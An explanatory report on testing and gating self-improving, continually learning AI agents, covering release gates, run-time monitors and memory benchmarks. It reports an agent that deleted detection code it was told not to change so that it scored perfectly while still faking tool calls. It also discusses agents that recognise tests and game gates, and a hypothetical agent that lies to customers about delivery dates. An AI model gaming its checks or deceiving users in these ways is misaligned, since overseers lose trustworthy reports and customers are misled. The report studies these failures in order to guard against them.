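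Pacchiardi and colleagues propose that evaluators study trajectories, meaning the paths a system's behaviour takes as it learns, instead of a single snapshot. They write the system's internal state after turn *t* of session *s* as *z*ₛ,ₜ, which includes its weights and memories. Its answer *y* to a request *x* is then a random draw from a distribution that depends on both:

*y* ~ *p*( · | *z*ₛ,ₜ, *x*)

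A frozen system does not change after release, so the results of a test at release apply to every later session. They may not apply to a system that keeps learning, because it can answer the same request differently a month later, and two customers' copies can come to behave differently.

Evaluators would first try to find out how learning can change a system's behavior. They would run many copies of the system through long periods of simulated use in a sandbox, a closed test environment. For CodeBot, they might create 200 copies and give each a different mix of honest and lying simulated users. After every 1,000 conversations, they would switch off learning so that the copies couldn't learn from the test, measure how often each copy refused harmful requests, and switch learning back on.

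The evaluators would then use these histories to train a monitor, a program that uses a system's current state and the requests it is about to receive to predict how its behaviour will change. After release, the monitor could warn that a particular customer's CodeBot was likely to stop refusing, early enough for someone to intervene. This is mostly still a plan, and the nearest working example that Pacchiardi and colleagues cite predicts how a model's behaviour shifts as evidence builds up within its input.

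People who hold this view have serious doubts about whether forecasts of a learning system's behavior can work. One doubt is that learning systems may be chaotic, like the weather, so that tiny differences grow until prediction is impossible. If the difference between two nearly identical copies doubled every session, a difference of one part in a million would become a complete difference after about 20 sessions. Measuring the starting point a thousand times more precisely would extend the forecast by only about ten sessions.

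Their other concern is that a system may have several attractors, states it tends to settle into and stay in. One group of CodeBots might settle into careful habits and another into careless ones, depending on their early users. If every copy in the sandbox became careful, the evaluators might never learn that the careless state existed. Even if all 200 copies stayed safe under realistic use, the result would be compatible with up to about 1.5% of copies going wrong, or 15,000 of a million customers' agents. No number of safe runs can rule out the danger, although a single bad run would prove it exists. An attacker could also search for the unusual sequence of requests that leads to the careless state.

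Pacchiardi and colleagues answer that developers can choose how their systems learn. Some update rules make small differences shrink over time, and a developer can pause or reverse learning when the forecasts become unreliable. No one knows whether a general-purpose agent can learn enough under such rules. Pacchiardi and colleagues want evaluators to start with today's agents, partly to find out how common chaos and multiple attractors are in practice.

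### What would count against this view

The clearest evidence against the argument about CodeBot would come from a real assistant that learned from its users for a year or more. Each month, evaluators would freeze a copy and repeat the full safety test, including requests from people who lie about their jobs. If the assistant kept refusing harmful requests as its skills improved, with only light character training, it would matter much less that skills and safe habits share weights. Cursor has the right kind of system, but the results Jackson and colleagues report for Composer cover speed, user satisfaction and whether its edits last.

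Evidence about goals would have to come from what agents do. Researchers could let agents reflect and save their conclusions for months, then give them and frozen copies of the same agents chances to break rules in tasks unlike their usual work. Records from companies' shared memories would ease the concern about spread between copies if they showed that bad notes usually disappear before other agents act on them. Old test results would be less of a worry if forecasts made in a sandbox matched what happened to customers' agents after release, including the agents of customers with unusual habits.

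People who hold this view should say in advance how long a system must stay safe before they would change their minds. Otherwise they could dismiss any stable system as one that hasn't gone wrong yet.

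## The view that learning is safe only within limits and behind tests

A third view, common among engineers and statisticians, accepts parts of the other two. On this view, learning produces both good and bad changes, and what matters is which ones reach customers. Nobody tested the shop agent's notes between January and June. Someone who holds this view would let the agent keep writing notes but accept each batch only as a gated update, which is tested before use. They might also insist on bounded updates, which the developer confines in advance to a limited range of settings or behaviour, such as refunds of up to £50.

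### Proof before change

The strictest test is a mathematical proof. Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, describes a program that can rewrite any part of its own code, but only after proving that the rewrite is useful. It starts with an ordinary problem-solving routine and a proof searcher. The searcher reasons from axioms about how the hardware works, what the starting code does, how the environment may respond and what counts as success. Success here means the total reward *r* that the machine can expect from now until the end of its life at time *T*:

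utility = E[ *r*(now) + … + *r*(*T*) ]

The proof searcher looks for a rewrite together with a proof that switching to it now gives higher utility than leaving the code alone. Leaving the code alone includes the option of finding a better rewrite later, so the machine won't make a rewrite with a small gain if waiting has higher utility. The machine can also rewrite the proof searcher.

The logician Kurt Gödel showed that any consistent formal system able to express arithmetic contains true statements it can't prove, so the machine has to pass up some real improvements because it can't prove them. A bigger obstacle is that the shop would need axioms about how its customers behave, and nobody has them. A proof would also guarantee improvement only as the axioms define success. If the shop had defined success as closing cases without complaints, the machine might correctly prove that giving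 improper refunds was an improvement.

### Tests in place of proof

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, replaced the proof with a test. Their system is a coding agent that edits the Python code around a frozen language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet. In each round, it picks an earlier version of itself from an archive, favouring versions with high scores and few descendants. That version reads the logs of its own test attempts, proposes a new feature and adds it to its code. The new agent then takes a coding test.

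After 80 rounds, the best agent's score had risen from 20.0% to 50.0% on SWE-bench, a set of real software problems. In a separate run on Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The agents had given themselves better editing tools and learned to make several attempts and choose the best. Some of the gains carried over to other tests. For example, the agent developed on SWE-bench scored 28.9% on Polyglot, about twice the starting agent's score.

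The archive accepts any new agent that runs and can still edit code, even one that scores lower than its parent. The best agent's line of descent includes two drops in score, so a rule that kept only improvements would have discarded some of its ancestors. Keeping weaker agents is harmless in a sandbox, where no customer depends on them. A company could search the same way and apply a strict test only before release.

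Zhang and colleagues assume that an agent that codes better will also be better at improving itself. According to *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), a successor called the Huxley-Gödel Machine guides its search by how well all of an agent's descendants perform. This is closer to Schmidhuber's idea of counting all the consequences of a rewrite.

In another experiment, an agent gamed its own check. When its input grew very long, the model sometimes made up a tool call and its result, such as a report that six software tests had passed. Zhang and colleagues wanted the system to fix this. Their code put special markers in the log whenever the agent really used a tool, so markers in text the model had written itself showed that it was faking a call. One agent reduced the problem honestly and scored 1.67 out of 2. Another scored a perfect 2.0 after only two modifications by deleting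 the marker code, which its instructions had told it not to change. A gate based only on scores would have chosen the second agent, even though its model could still fake tool calls and the check could no longer detect them.

The researchers had hidden the checking functions from the agent, and they found that it cheated this way more often when they didn't. But the agent could still edit the code that contained the markers. Some later designs therefore separate the test from the system that proposes changes. In *HarnessEvolve* (2026), an independent gate agent rejects edits that copy failed test questions and their answers into the agent's files. *Falsifiable Release Gates for Self-Improving Systems* (2026) returns to proof, but only to show that an agent can't bypass a gate, which is much easier than proving that each update is good. A program exhaustively checks a simplified model of the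 system for any way around the safety controls, and the researchers also run it on deliberately broken models to confirm that it can detect a failure.

Other researchers are giving the system more control over its own improvement. Zhang and colleagues kept the rules for choosing parents and managing the archive fixed. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) describes later systems, such as Hyperagents, that can also edit the procedure they use to modify themselves.

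### A lower bound on the new version's performance

Even a test that the agent can't tamper with gives noisy scores. *PACE* (ZayxShawn, 2026) studied the usual rule for self-improving agents, which is to keep a change if the test score goes up. Small language models repeatedly revised their own instructions, using the same 40 problems to judge each change. Fresh problems then showed which changes had really helped. When no large improvement was available, the agents still accepted 13 to 21 useless or harmful changes per run. The most fragile agent lost 4.9 percentage points of accuracy.

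*High Confidence Policy Improvement* (Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh, 2015) presents a method that accepts a new policy, or rule for choosing actions, only if a cautious estimate of its performance meets a minimum set by the user. This minimum is often the current policy's performance. The user also sets *δ*, the acceptable chance of passing a policy that falls below the minimum. The method uses a fifth of the old records to find one candidate and the rest to test it. If the candidate fails, the current policy stays in place.

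The old records show what happened under the old policy, so the method reweights them. Suppose the shop's agent handles late parcels by offering a replacement 20% of the time and a refund 80% of the time, and a candidate would offer each 40% and 60% of the time. Each replacement in the records then counts double, because the candidate would choose it twice as often, and each refund counts as three quarters of a case. If a case involves several decisions, the method multiplies their ratios:

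*X* = result × (new chance of action 1 ÷ old chance) × (new chance of action 2 ÷ old chance) × …

One version of the method then calculates a lower bound from the average of *X* over *n* test cases, their standard deviation *s*, and a multiplier *t* from standard statistical tables, which is about 1.645 for large samples when *δ* is 5%:

lower bound = average of *X* − *t* × *s* ÷ √*n*

Suppose the old agent properly resolves 79% of cases overall, 91% when it offers a replacement and 76% when it offers a refund. The candidate's estimated performance is 0.4 × 91% + 0.6 × 76% = 82%. The standard deviation is about 0.63.

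With 1,250 old records, the shop would use 250 to find the candidate and 1,000 to test it. The lower bound is 0.82 − 1.645 × 0.63 ÷ √1,000, or 78.7%. This is below 79%, so the shop keeps the old agent. If the shop has 5,000 records and uses 4,000 for testing, the same 82% estimate gives a lower bound of 80.4%, and the shop accepts the candidate. At 10,000 cases a month, the shop needs about two weeks of records for the safer decision, instead of four days.

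This version assumes that the average of *X* roughly follows a bell curve. Thomas and colleagues also give a stricter version without that assumption, which needs more data. On a standard simulated driving problem, the stricter version needed 900 recorded attempts to find an improvement, while a less strict version needed as few as 50. The methods were allowed to wrongly approve a policy in up to 5% of cases. They did so in fewer than 0.6% of cases on the driving problem, and never in a simple grid world or an advertising task based on real company data.

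A gate can also protect something other than average performance. *Preventing undesirable behavior of intelligent machines* (Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues, 2019) presents a method that lets the user define a harm and limit the chance that a new policy makes it worse. The method was tested on simulated insulin dosing for type 1 diabetes. An ordinary learning algorithm often proposed doses that made low blood sugar more common, even though its score penalised low blood sugar. The gated algorithm never did so in 200 trials, and it found improvements with one to five months of data. The shop's June agent would pass a gate on cases resolved but fail one on improper refunds.

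When evidence is limited, a candidate policy can replace the old one for only some cases. In *Policy Learning with Abstention* (2025), the new policy can abstain on some cases, and the baseline policy handles those.

Reweighting old records works badly for agents that take many steps. If a candidate is twice as likely as the old agent to take each of ten steps, a record of those steps counts 1,024 times, and a few such records can dominate the estimate. ZayxShawn's gate instead runs both versions on the same problems and ignores those that both get right or both get wrong. It starts with a score of 1, which it multiplies by 1.5 each time only the new version is right and halves each time only the old one is. The gate accepts the change once the score reaches 20, which takes at least eight wins for the new version. A version that is no better than the old one has at most a 5% chance of ever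 reaching that score, so the developer can stop testing as soon as it does. In a trial with one real improvement among noisy proposals, the gate accepted only the improvement. *SAGE* (Wang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) applied a similar paired test to edits of an agent's skill file. The test lowered the rate of regressions in 19 of 20 settings, in one case from 36.5% to zero.

### Overriding the learner while it runs

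A gate judges a version before release, while a run-time limit judges each action, so it can restrain a learner that nobody has tested. One well-known design is the Simplex architecture. According to *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025), engineers first proposed it for testing complex new controllers on safety-critical systems and updating controllers while they run. It combines a high-performance controller that nobody has shown to be safe, a simple backup controller, and a monitor that chooses between them. *A Universal Framework for Generalized Run Time Assurance with JAX Automatic Differentiation* (2022) expresses the monitor's rule as a formula, which in words is:

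action taken = the learner's action, if it leads to a safe state; otherwise the backup's action

A state is safe only if the backup can still prevent an accident from there. The monitor can enforce this however badly the learner has been trained. Suppose a warehouse robot is moving towards a wall at 2 metres per second. It can slow down by 1 metre per second every second, so it needs 2 metres to stop. The monitor checks every half second, and the robot travels 1 metre between checks. If the robot is 3.5 metres from the wall and the learner chooses to continue, the monitor allows it, because the robot will still have 2.5 metres left at the next check. At 2.8 metres, continuing would leave only 1.8 metres, so the monitor brakes immediately and the robot stops 0.8 metres from the wall.

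Aircraft use the same idea. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) describes an automatic ground-collision avoidance system whose backup is a fixed manoeuvre that rolls the plane and pulls it up. Engineers usually have to verify the backup in advance, but *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) proves that checks during operation can replace this step. In its case study, neural networks safely steered groups of F-16 aircraft despite occasionally giving unsafe commands.

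Keeping a learning system safe limits its performance. Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026), in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, explain that the learner can act freely only where engineers have certified that the backup can recover. If they certify too small a region, the backup takes over when it doesn't need to. Safety filters, which adjust the learner's commands to keep them safe, can cause chattering, or rapid switching. Jäger and colleagues let the system choose among several backups to suit the situation, so the learner can act freely in more situations. Their design kept a mobile robot safe when they introduced faults, and when its main controller had learned by imitation.

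Run-time limits work best where engineers can describe safety in numbers and predict what an action will do. Even for self-driving cars, *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) notes that most filters check for dangers such as collisions and leaving the road, but don't check whether the car can still complete its trip. The shop's payment software can enforce a £50 cap, but it can't determine whether a £30 refund is proper. For CodeBot, the imaginary coding assistant, a safe set may not exist, because whether a program is harmful can depend on whether a security tester or a criminal uses it.

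### What happens after a hundred proposals

The 5% error rate in these examples applies to a single test, so the chance of accepting at least one harmful update grows as more are tested. If a system proposes 100 harmful updates and each has an independent 5% chance of passing, five will pass on average, and the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰, or 99.4%.

Specialists can get this wrong too. Thomas and colleagues originally wrote that the chance of accepting at least one bad policy over *k* rounds was at most 2*δ*. Thomas corrected this to *kδ* in *Errata for "High Confidence Policy Improvement"* (2017). With *δ* at 5%, the corrected limit reaches 100% after 20 rounds, so it no longer provides any guarantee.

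One remedy is to divide the 5% among all the tests. For 100 proposals, each test gets 0.05%, and the multiplier in the lower-bound formula doubles from about 1.645 to 3.29. The shop's candidate, which passed with 4,000 test cases, would fail because its lower bound would be 78.7%. It would need about 4,800 test cases to pass, compared with about 1,200 at the 5% level.

If proposals never stop coming, the developer can give each test a smaller share of the 5%, such as 2.5%, then 1.25%, and so on. The total never exceeds 5%, but the tenth proposal gets only about 0.005%. *Statistical Gödel Machines* (2025) uses an error budget for the whole run to limit the chance of ever accepting an update that doesn't help. *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates* (2026) also gives each edit a shrinking share, but it doesn't prove that the complete system is safe when the agent proposing edits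 may exploit weaknesses in the test. *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems* (2026) proves that, under certain conditions, a gate can't keep accepting improvements forever if the risk it allows per update shrinks quickly enough to keep the total finite, as it does when the *n*th update's risk is proportional to 1/*n*². Such a gate must eventually accept more risk or nearly stop improving the system.

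A developer who can tolerate a few mistakes can limit the share of accepted updates that are bad, instead of the chance of ever accepting one. Gao, Qi and Cui (2026), in *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees*, do this with a gate whose tests become less strict as it accepts more updates. On question-answering and coding tasks, about 46% of accepted updates were inferior to the version they replaced when agents kept every change that raised the score, compared with fewer than 3% under the new gate. The agents also improved more than they did with stricter statistical gates.

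ZayxShawn thinks this kind of correction across rounds is unnecessary, and found that one version of it sometimes missed the only real improvement. The right choice depends largely on how much harm a mistake would do. A shop that can restore last week's notes can tolerate one bad update in 20, but the maker of an insulin pump has good reason to limit the chance of even one.

### How small losses add up

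Gates often accept updates that might be slightly worse, because a new version may be cheaper or better in some other way, and proving that it has lost nothing can take an enormous amount of data. But if each update may be 0.5 percentage points worse than the one before, 20 updates can lower performance by 10 points without breaking the rule. Medical statisticians call this "bio-creep". The standard of treatment can gradually fall when researchers show only that each new drug is almost as good as the last.

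Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019), in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, studied whether bio-creep could happen to medical software when US regulators were considering letting manufacturers make updates under a procedure agreed in advance. They simulated software that decides whether a patient has a disease. Sensitivity is the share of ill patients it correctly identifies, and specificity is the share of healthy patients it correctly clears. An update was acceptable if it was no more than 5 points worse on either measure and better on at least one. They compared six approval policies:

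- **Fixed** keeps the original model.
- **Blind** approves every update.
- **Reset** compares each update with the last approved model.
- **Baseline** compares it with the original model.
- **BAC** compares it with every model approved so far and limits the expected number of bad approvals in any period of a set length.
- **BABR** makes the same comparisons but allows more room for error after a model proves clearly better than earlier ones.

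The table shows the sensitivity of the model in use at the end of three simulations. Feng and colleagues left Blind out of the first because it would always end up with a useless model.

| Policy | Proposals slowly get worse | Proposals improve, then alternately worsen and improve | Developer retrains on more and more data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 78.8% | 69.7% | 57.4% |
| Blind | – | 71.1% | 95.8% |
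| Reset | 71.5% | 80.1% | 95.6% |
| Baseline | 77.9% | 74.9% | 95.8% |
| BAC | 77.8% | 79.9% | 95.2% |
| BABR | 77.7% | 79.9% | 95.4% |

In the first simulation, each proposed update made one measure 2.5 points worse and the other 1.25 points better, and the measure that got worse alternated. Reset approved about nine of these updates and lost about 7 points on both measures. Baseline avoided this loss, but in the second simulation it allowed a much improved model to get worse, because the later versions still looked acceptable compared with the weak original. BAC and BABR avoided both problems by comparing each update with the best earlier models as well as the latest.

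In the third simulation, the fixed model ended almost 40 points behind all the others because it did not learn. Careful gating also lowered performance, because BAC took longer to approve good updates. Averaged over the whole run, BAC's sensitivity was 83%, compared with 92% for Blind.

These results depend on fairly stable conditions. When Feng and colleagues made the models' relative performance change frequently, BAC ended with a sensitivity of 63%, compared with 77% for the fixed model, although the gap averaged only about 2 points over the whole run. A follow-up, *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020), looks for policies that still control errors when the data shift. An update can itself cause a shift, for example when customers discover that the updated system gives refunds to people who complain twice.

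A simple defence for the shop is to keep the best earlier versions and test each new one against all of them. If it rejects any update that is more than 0.5 points worse than the best version so far, the total loss stays within 0.5 points, as long as the tests are right. Feng and colleagues also suggest that experts do a full review every couple of years, with an automatic gate handling updates in between.

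### Harms nobody measures and tests the system recognises

Gates can't catch a harm that nobody measures. Suppose the shop's agent learns to calm customers by promising made-up delivery dates. A gate on resolved cases and improper refunds would pass this agent, and a larger test would make the shop more confident in it. Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues say that their method doesn't address behaviour the user never considered. The shop can start measuring false promises once someone notices them, but customers will already have heard some by then.

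Adding every measure anyone can think of can also block good updates. If a good update has a 90% chance of passing each of 20 independent tests, it has only a 12% chance of passing them all. The shop could raise that chance with larger tests or looser limits, but larger tests take longer and looser limits let more harm through.

A gate also fails if the system behaves differently during the test. The lower-bound formula assumes that test cases resemble real ones. If an agent pays improper refunds in 1% of test cases and 4% of real ones, more test data will only make the 1% estimate more precise. The difference can arise without any plan to deceive. Suppose the shop's test orders all use the same made-up surname, and the agent saves a note to check orders with that name carefully. The gate accepts the note because it improves the test score, but the note doesn't make the agent more careful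 with other orders.

Repeated testing can make it more common for updates to pass only because the system recognises the test. A gate that selects for high scores becomes a learning signal, and the system can game it like any other. Suppose that 10 of 1,000 proposed updates are real improvements and 20 others score well only because the updated system recognises the test. A gate that passes all 30 and rejects the rest has made no statistical errors on its own test, yet two thirds of the updates it accepts are not real improvements.

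Run-time limits such as the £50 cap still work here, because they apply to real actions whether or not the agent thinks someone is testing it. The shop can also make the test more like real use by giving the new version 100 of the month's 10,000 real cases and auditing all 100. At a 4% rate of improper refunds, the auditor should expect to find about four, compared with one at the old rate. But a fault that occurs once in 10,000 cases has only a 1% chance of appearing among those 100.

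## Do AI agents get better with practice?

A gate can only accept or reject the changes a system produces, so it is useful only if some of them are improvements. The shop's agent resolved 80% of its cases in January and 90% in June, but its notes may have contributed little to the increase, since June's customers might have had easier problems.

### Separating learning from ability

To find out what an agent has learned, evaluators run it twice on the same cases, once with everything it has retained and once with an empty memory. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* recommends this comparison too. Suppose the June agent resolves 90% of June's cases with its notes and 84% without them. The notes added six points, and the other four came from easier cases. Evaluators often report the gain as a share of the improvement that was still possible:

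normalised gain = (score with memory − score without memory) ÷ (maximum score − score without memory)

For the shop, this is 6 ÷ 16, or 37.5%. The notes prevented 37.5% of the failures the agent would have had without them.

A high score alone is not evidence of learning. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3, a test of how well a system picks up skills in unfamiliar environments. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the model could carry forward notes it chose to keep, but the score doesn't show how much those notes helped.

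### Plain history against memory systems

*Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026) compared agents with and without memory on six kinds of work: monitoring radio channels, changing an unfamiliar codebase, querying a database, analysing disease outbreaks, forecasting sales and playing poker. Each involves hidden patterns that an agent can discover only by doing the work. In the database task, for example, an agent answers 40 questions about product reviews. The tables have obscure names, and some prices are in cents while others are in dollars. The agent can make up to 15 queries per question and scores higher if it uses fewer. Halfway through, the tables change, so some of what the agent has learned becomes wrong.

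The simplest form of memory, the full history, showed the model the whole record of earlier problems each time. Another gave the model a notepad to rewrite as it worked. Mem0 extracts facts automatically and looks up the ten most relevant, and ACE maintains a "playbook" of lessons. The coding agents Claude Code and Codex summarise older material when a conversation gets long.

| Model | Form of memory | Normalised gain | Average cost of a run |
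|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Full history | 25.4% | $30 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Claude Code | 23.9% | $39 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Notepad | 18.2% | $32 |
| GPT-5.4 | Mem0 | 20.2% | $18 |
| GPT-5.4 | Full history | 20.1% | $18 |
| GPT-5.4 | Codex | 14.6% | $27 |
| GPT-5.4 | ACE | 8.6% | $63 |
| GPT-5.4 | Notepad | 7.8% | $14 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Notepad | 9.4% | $13 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Full history | 6.2% | $15 |

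All 12 systems tested did better on average with their experience than without it, but even the best achieved only about a quarter of the possible improvement. Asawa and colleagues conclude that full history beats dedicated memory systems. This holds in most comparisons, but Mem0 matched full history on gain with GPT-5.4, and the notepad was slightly ahead with Gemini 3.1 Pro. On the public leaderboard, Snorkel AI's *Continual Learning Bench*, Claude Code ties with full history for the largest gain.

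Keeping the full history preserves the evidence. A model that condenses its experience into notes may lose details that matter later, or record a coincidence as a rule. Asawa and colleagues often saw agents keep a mistaken early belief after feedback showed their answers were wrong. But each task in the benchmark has at most a few dozen problems or scans, with 90 in the longest one described. The shop's agent handles 10,000 cases a month and couldn't reread them all before every reply.

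With GPT-5.4, full history also gave almost no advantage on the first problem after conditions changed. Nearly all the gain came once the agent had feedback under the new conditions. Sonnet 4.6 with a notepad learned new things more slowly but carried over more of what it had already learned.

The averages hide large differences between tasks. Agents learned a lot about forecasting sales and almost nothing about disease outbreaks, where they seem to have relied on misleading correlations. In the database task, the leading system's memory helped mainly by keeping the agent's score from falling to zero, as it frequently did without the memory.

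### Work that comes back

The problems in Continual Learning Bench are designed to share hidden patterns, unlike the problems in many jobs. *AgentCL* (Shu, Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) arranged coding, research and reasoning tasks into controlled sequences, where later tasks could reuse parts of earlier solutions, and naive sequences, where such reuse wasn't guaranteed. The controlled sequences showed clear differences between memory designs. In the naive sequences, and on separate tasks held back for testing, memory often helped only a little and sometimes made agents worse.

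Even when a task comes back, an agent may have saved the wrong thing. Continual-ARC, a benchmark from November 2026, gives agents small grid puzzles that disappear for a while and then return with new inputs, so agents can reuse a saved method but not a saved answer. Each wrong answer or demonstration uses one unit of a 16-unit budget, and failing to solve a puzzle uses all 16.

*Told what to keep, they keep it* (2026), a blog post about the benchmark, reports that three agent systems using the model GPT-6 Luna saved almost none of the budget with their memories on default settings. One system, hermes-agent, loaded its skill files on nearly all of 175 returns, but the files contained only general advice. When the researchers told the systems to keep one working program per puzzle, the systems saved between 17% and 62% of what learning could have saved.

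Some of hermes-agent's notes may have hurt its performance. It solved 52% of puzzles when its memory returned something that named the puzzle, compared with 81% the rest of the time. Harder puzzles may have left more notes behind, which would explain part of the difference. But at its low-effort setting, the agent ran code only 2.7 times per puzzle with memory on, compared with 15.4 times with memory off, so it may have been relying on remembered advice instead of working out the answer.

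*8 Ways to Make Agent Memory Earn Its Keep* (Lorica, 2026) describes another system, which saved a rule for every recurring puzzle but picked six notes to load before it saw which puzzle was next. The right rule was among them only 40 of the 154 times a puzzle returned and its rule was available.

### Newer models keep better notes

The published Continual Learning Bench results stop at Claude Opus 4.7, and later models seem to learn more from the same work. Anthropic used the benchmark's database task in its November 2026 study of agent memory. *Anthropic 揭秘 Claude 智能体记忆架构* (杨, 2026) reports that Sonnet 4.6 saved guesses it hadn't tested. Opus 5 was the first to save rules it had checked, along with past answers and warnings about traps. The newer Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 gained substantially from their memories.

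Anthropic also had its models play the video game *Pokémon Red*. Over 10,000 steps, the older Sonnet 3.7 wrote 413 memory files, recording battles, items and conversations indiscriminately, and won one badge. Fable 5 kept about ten files, containing plans and rules it had tested, and won four badges. Opus 5.5 finished the game. These results don't show how much the notes contributed, because a stronger model would presumably get further even without notes.

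Comparisons within a single model are more informative. In one experiment Lorica describes, more explicit instructions about memory raised an older model's score from 0.364 to 0.641. Stronger models often did better with a broad goal than with detailed rules. 杨 adds that telling models to record only their failures reduced the benefit of memory. So a shop that upgrades its agent's model should probably retest its memory instructions, even if they worked well before.

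### Skills written by people and by agents

Agents can also keep procedures, or "skills", but the early evidence looked bad for learning. *SkillsBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 combinations of model and agent software on 87 tasks from fields such as finance, cybersecurity and natural science. Skills written by people raised the average pass rate from 33.9% to 50.5%, and every combination improved. Three of the combinations also wrote their own skills, which lowered their pass rates by 8.1 to 11.5 points compared with using no skills. Skills written by people raised the pass rates of the same three by 18.2 to 24.8 points.

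Li and colleagues looked through the records to find out why. Sometimes the agent never found the skill it had written. Writing the skills also took effort away from the task, and some contained errors stated with confidence. But the agents wrote the skills before attempting the task, so they had no experience to draw on.

An agent does much better if it revises the skills it writes. *Skill^∞* (2026) describes a system that starts from a generic skill and repeatedly improves it. On SkillsBench, an agent with these skills passed 60.7% of tasks, compared with 56.4% with skills written by people, 45.5% with no skills and 42.9% with skills the agent wrote without this process. Agents can therefore write skills at least as useful as people's, though the benchmark measures only whether the task succeeds and would not detect an unsafe shortcut.

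Agents could lose some of this benefit as their skill library grows. *How Well Do Agentic Skills Work in the Wild* (2026) tested skills written by people under more realistic conditions. Performance dropped substantially when agents had to decide which skills to load, and when the useful skills were mixed with irrelevant ones from a collection of 34,000. Li and colleagues also found that focused skills with no more than three parts worked better than exhaustive ones.

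### Robots that learn from their own attempts

Some of the strongest evidence that practice works comes from robots. In November 2025, the company Physical Intelligence described π\*0.6, a model that controls a robot's movements from camera images and written instructions. Its developers first trained it on demonstrations, then improved it in several steps:

1. The robot attempts a task, such as making an espresso, while a person watches and sometimes takes over to correct a mistake.
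2. People record whether each attempt succeeded.
3. A second neural network learns to estimate, at any moment in an attempt, how close the robot is to finishing successfully.
4. The developers use these estimates to label each action as better or worse than expected.
5. They retrain the robot's model on all the actions with their labels, and then ask it for the better kind.

The robot learns from its failures as well as its successes, because the labels mark which actions to avoid. On some of the hardest tasks, this training more than doubled how many the robot completed per hour and roughly halved its failure rate.

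Physical Intelligence also had one robot make espresso drinks for 13 hours and another fold unfamiliar laundry in a new home for more than two hours without interruption. These runs show endurance. The failure rates are better evidence of learning because they compare the same kind of robot before and after practice.

The robots had advantages that the shop's agent lacks. Anyone can see whether a cup contains coffee, and a person was there to correct mistakes. The developers also retrained in batches, as Cursor does with Composer, so they could test a new version before using it. But practice is slow for robots. Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026) point out in *Physical AI* that each real attempt uses time, energy and equipment, and often needs a person to supervise or set things up again.

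### A system that learned to find nothing

*Optimization Instability in Autonomous Agents* (2026), from Massachusetts General Hospital, describes an AI system whose attempts to improve itself made it useless. Its agents repeatedly rewrote their own instructions for detecting symptoms in clinical text. Shortness of breath was present in 23% of cases, chest pain in 12%, and the "brain fog" that can follow COVID in 3%. Sensitivity swung between 100% and zero from one revision to another, and the swings were worse for rarer symptoms.

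For brain fog, the system reached 95% accuracy without finding a single case. In 1,000 records with 30 real cases, this would mean missing all 30 and wrongly flagging 20 other patients. A program that always answered "no" would be 97% accurate. Averaging sensitivity and specificity instead gives (0% + 98%) ÷ 2 = 49%, about the same as tossing a coin.

The small number of positive cases probably caused some of the instability. A test set of 200 records would contain about six cases of brain fog, so detecting one more would raise sensitivity by about 17 percentage points. An agent that rewrites its instructions after every such change is responding mostly to chance.

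The researchers first tried adding a second agent to guide the process, which made the swings worse. When the system became too cautious, the guide pushed it to detect more. It then raised too many false alarms, and the next revision overcorrected again. They got better results when they let the process finish and had another agent pick the best version from the whole run. That version beat experts' lists of search terms by 331% on brain fog and 7% on chest pain.

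The agents had therefore produced a good set of instructions along the way, and the danger was in automatically using the last one. But the highest of many noisy scores is partly due to luck, so a hospital would still need to test the chosen set on fresh records before relying on it.

### Does consistency rise with average success?

An agent can succeed more often on average and still become harder to depend on. Suppose the shop's agent handles five equally common kinds of case. It always resolves four of them and never resolves the fifth, so its average is 80%. The manager can send the fifth kind to a person and leave the rest to the agent. After six months of notes, the agent resolves every kind 90% of the time, and the manager no longer knows which cases to send to a person. The average has risen by ten points, but for the four kinds the agent used to handle perfectly, the chance of resolving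 five cases in a row has fallen from 100% to 59%.

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026), by Stephan Rabanser, Sayash Kapoor, Arvind Narayanan and colleagues, divides reliability into four parts: whether an agent gives the same result when it repeats a task, whether it copes with small changes in conditions, whether its failures are predictable, and how much harm they do. The paper found that, across 14 models and two benchmarks, recent gains in ability had brought only small improvements in reliability.

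They compared different models and did not follow one agent as it gained experience, so their result is only indirect evidence about practice. But it suggests the shop shouldn't assume its agent has become more consistent just because it resolves more cases.

The direct evidence is mixed. The database agent in Continual Learning Bench had fewer complete failures when it kept its memory. But *Persistent Agents Need Sequential RL to Perform* (Voss, 2026) reports that Romain Froger and colleagues found agents less reliable when nobody reset their working environment between tasks. Most benchmarks reset it every time, so they don't measure this problem. Training the agents on sequences of tasks made them more reliable, including in settings they hadn't trained on.

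### What separates gains from losses

Whether an agent gets better with practice depends partly on whether it corrects old lessons. An outdated note can be worse than no note. *The State of Agent Memory* (Bronsdon, 2026) cites a study in which an agent that only added to its memory scored 0.21 once the facts had changed, while an agent with no memory scored 0.31. Other notes are wrong from the start. In Anthropic's *Pokémon* experiment, Claude wrote down the wrong position for a building and kept walking into the same trap. It escaped after the background review of its memory, called "dreaming", compared the note with the original record and corrected it. That correction relied on the original record, which is a good reason to keep the history as well as the notes.

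Salesforce Research's *EvoHarnessBench* found that giving leading agents more tools, skills or helper agents can make them fail at tasks they used to solve, even though their weights stay the same. Agents that share a memory can also damage it. Lorica describes a group of agents that updated one table of contract terms at the same time and kept only 41 of the 57 facts they needed. With a separate page for each contract, they kept all 57.

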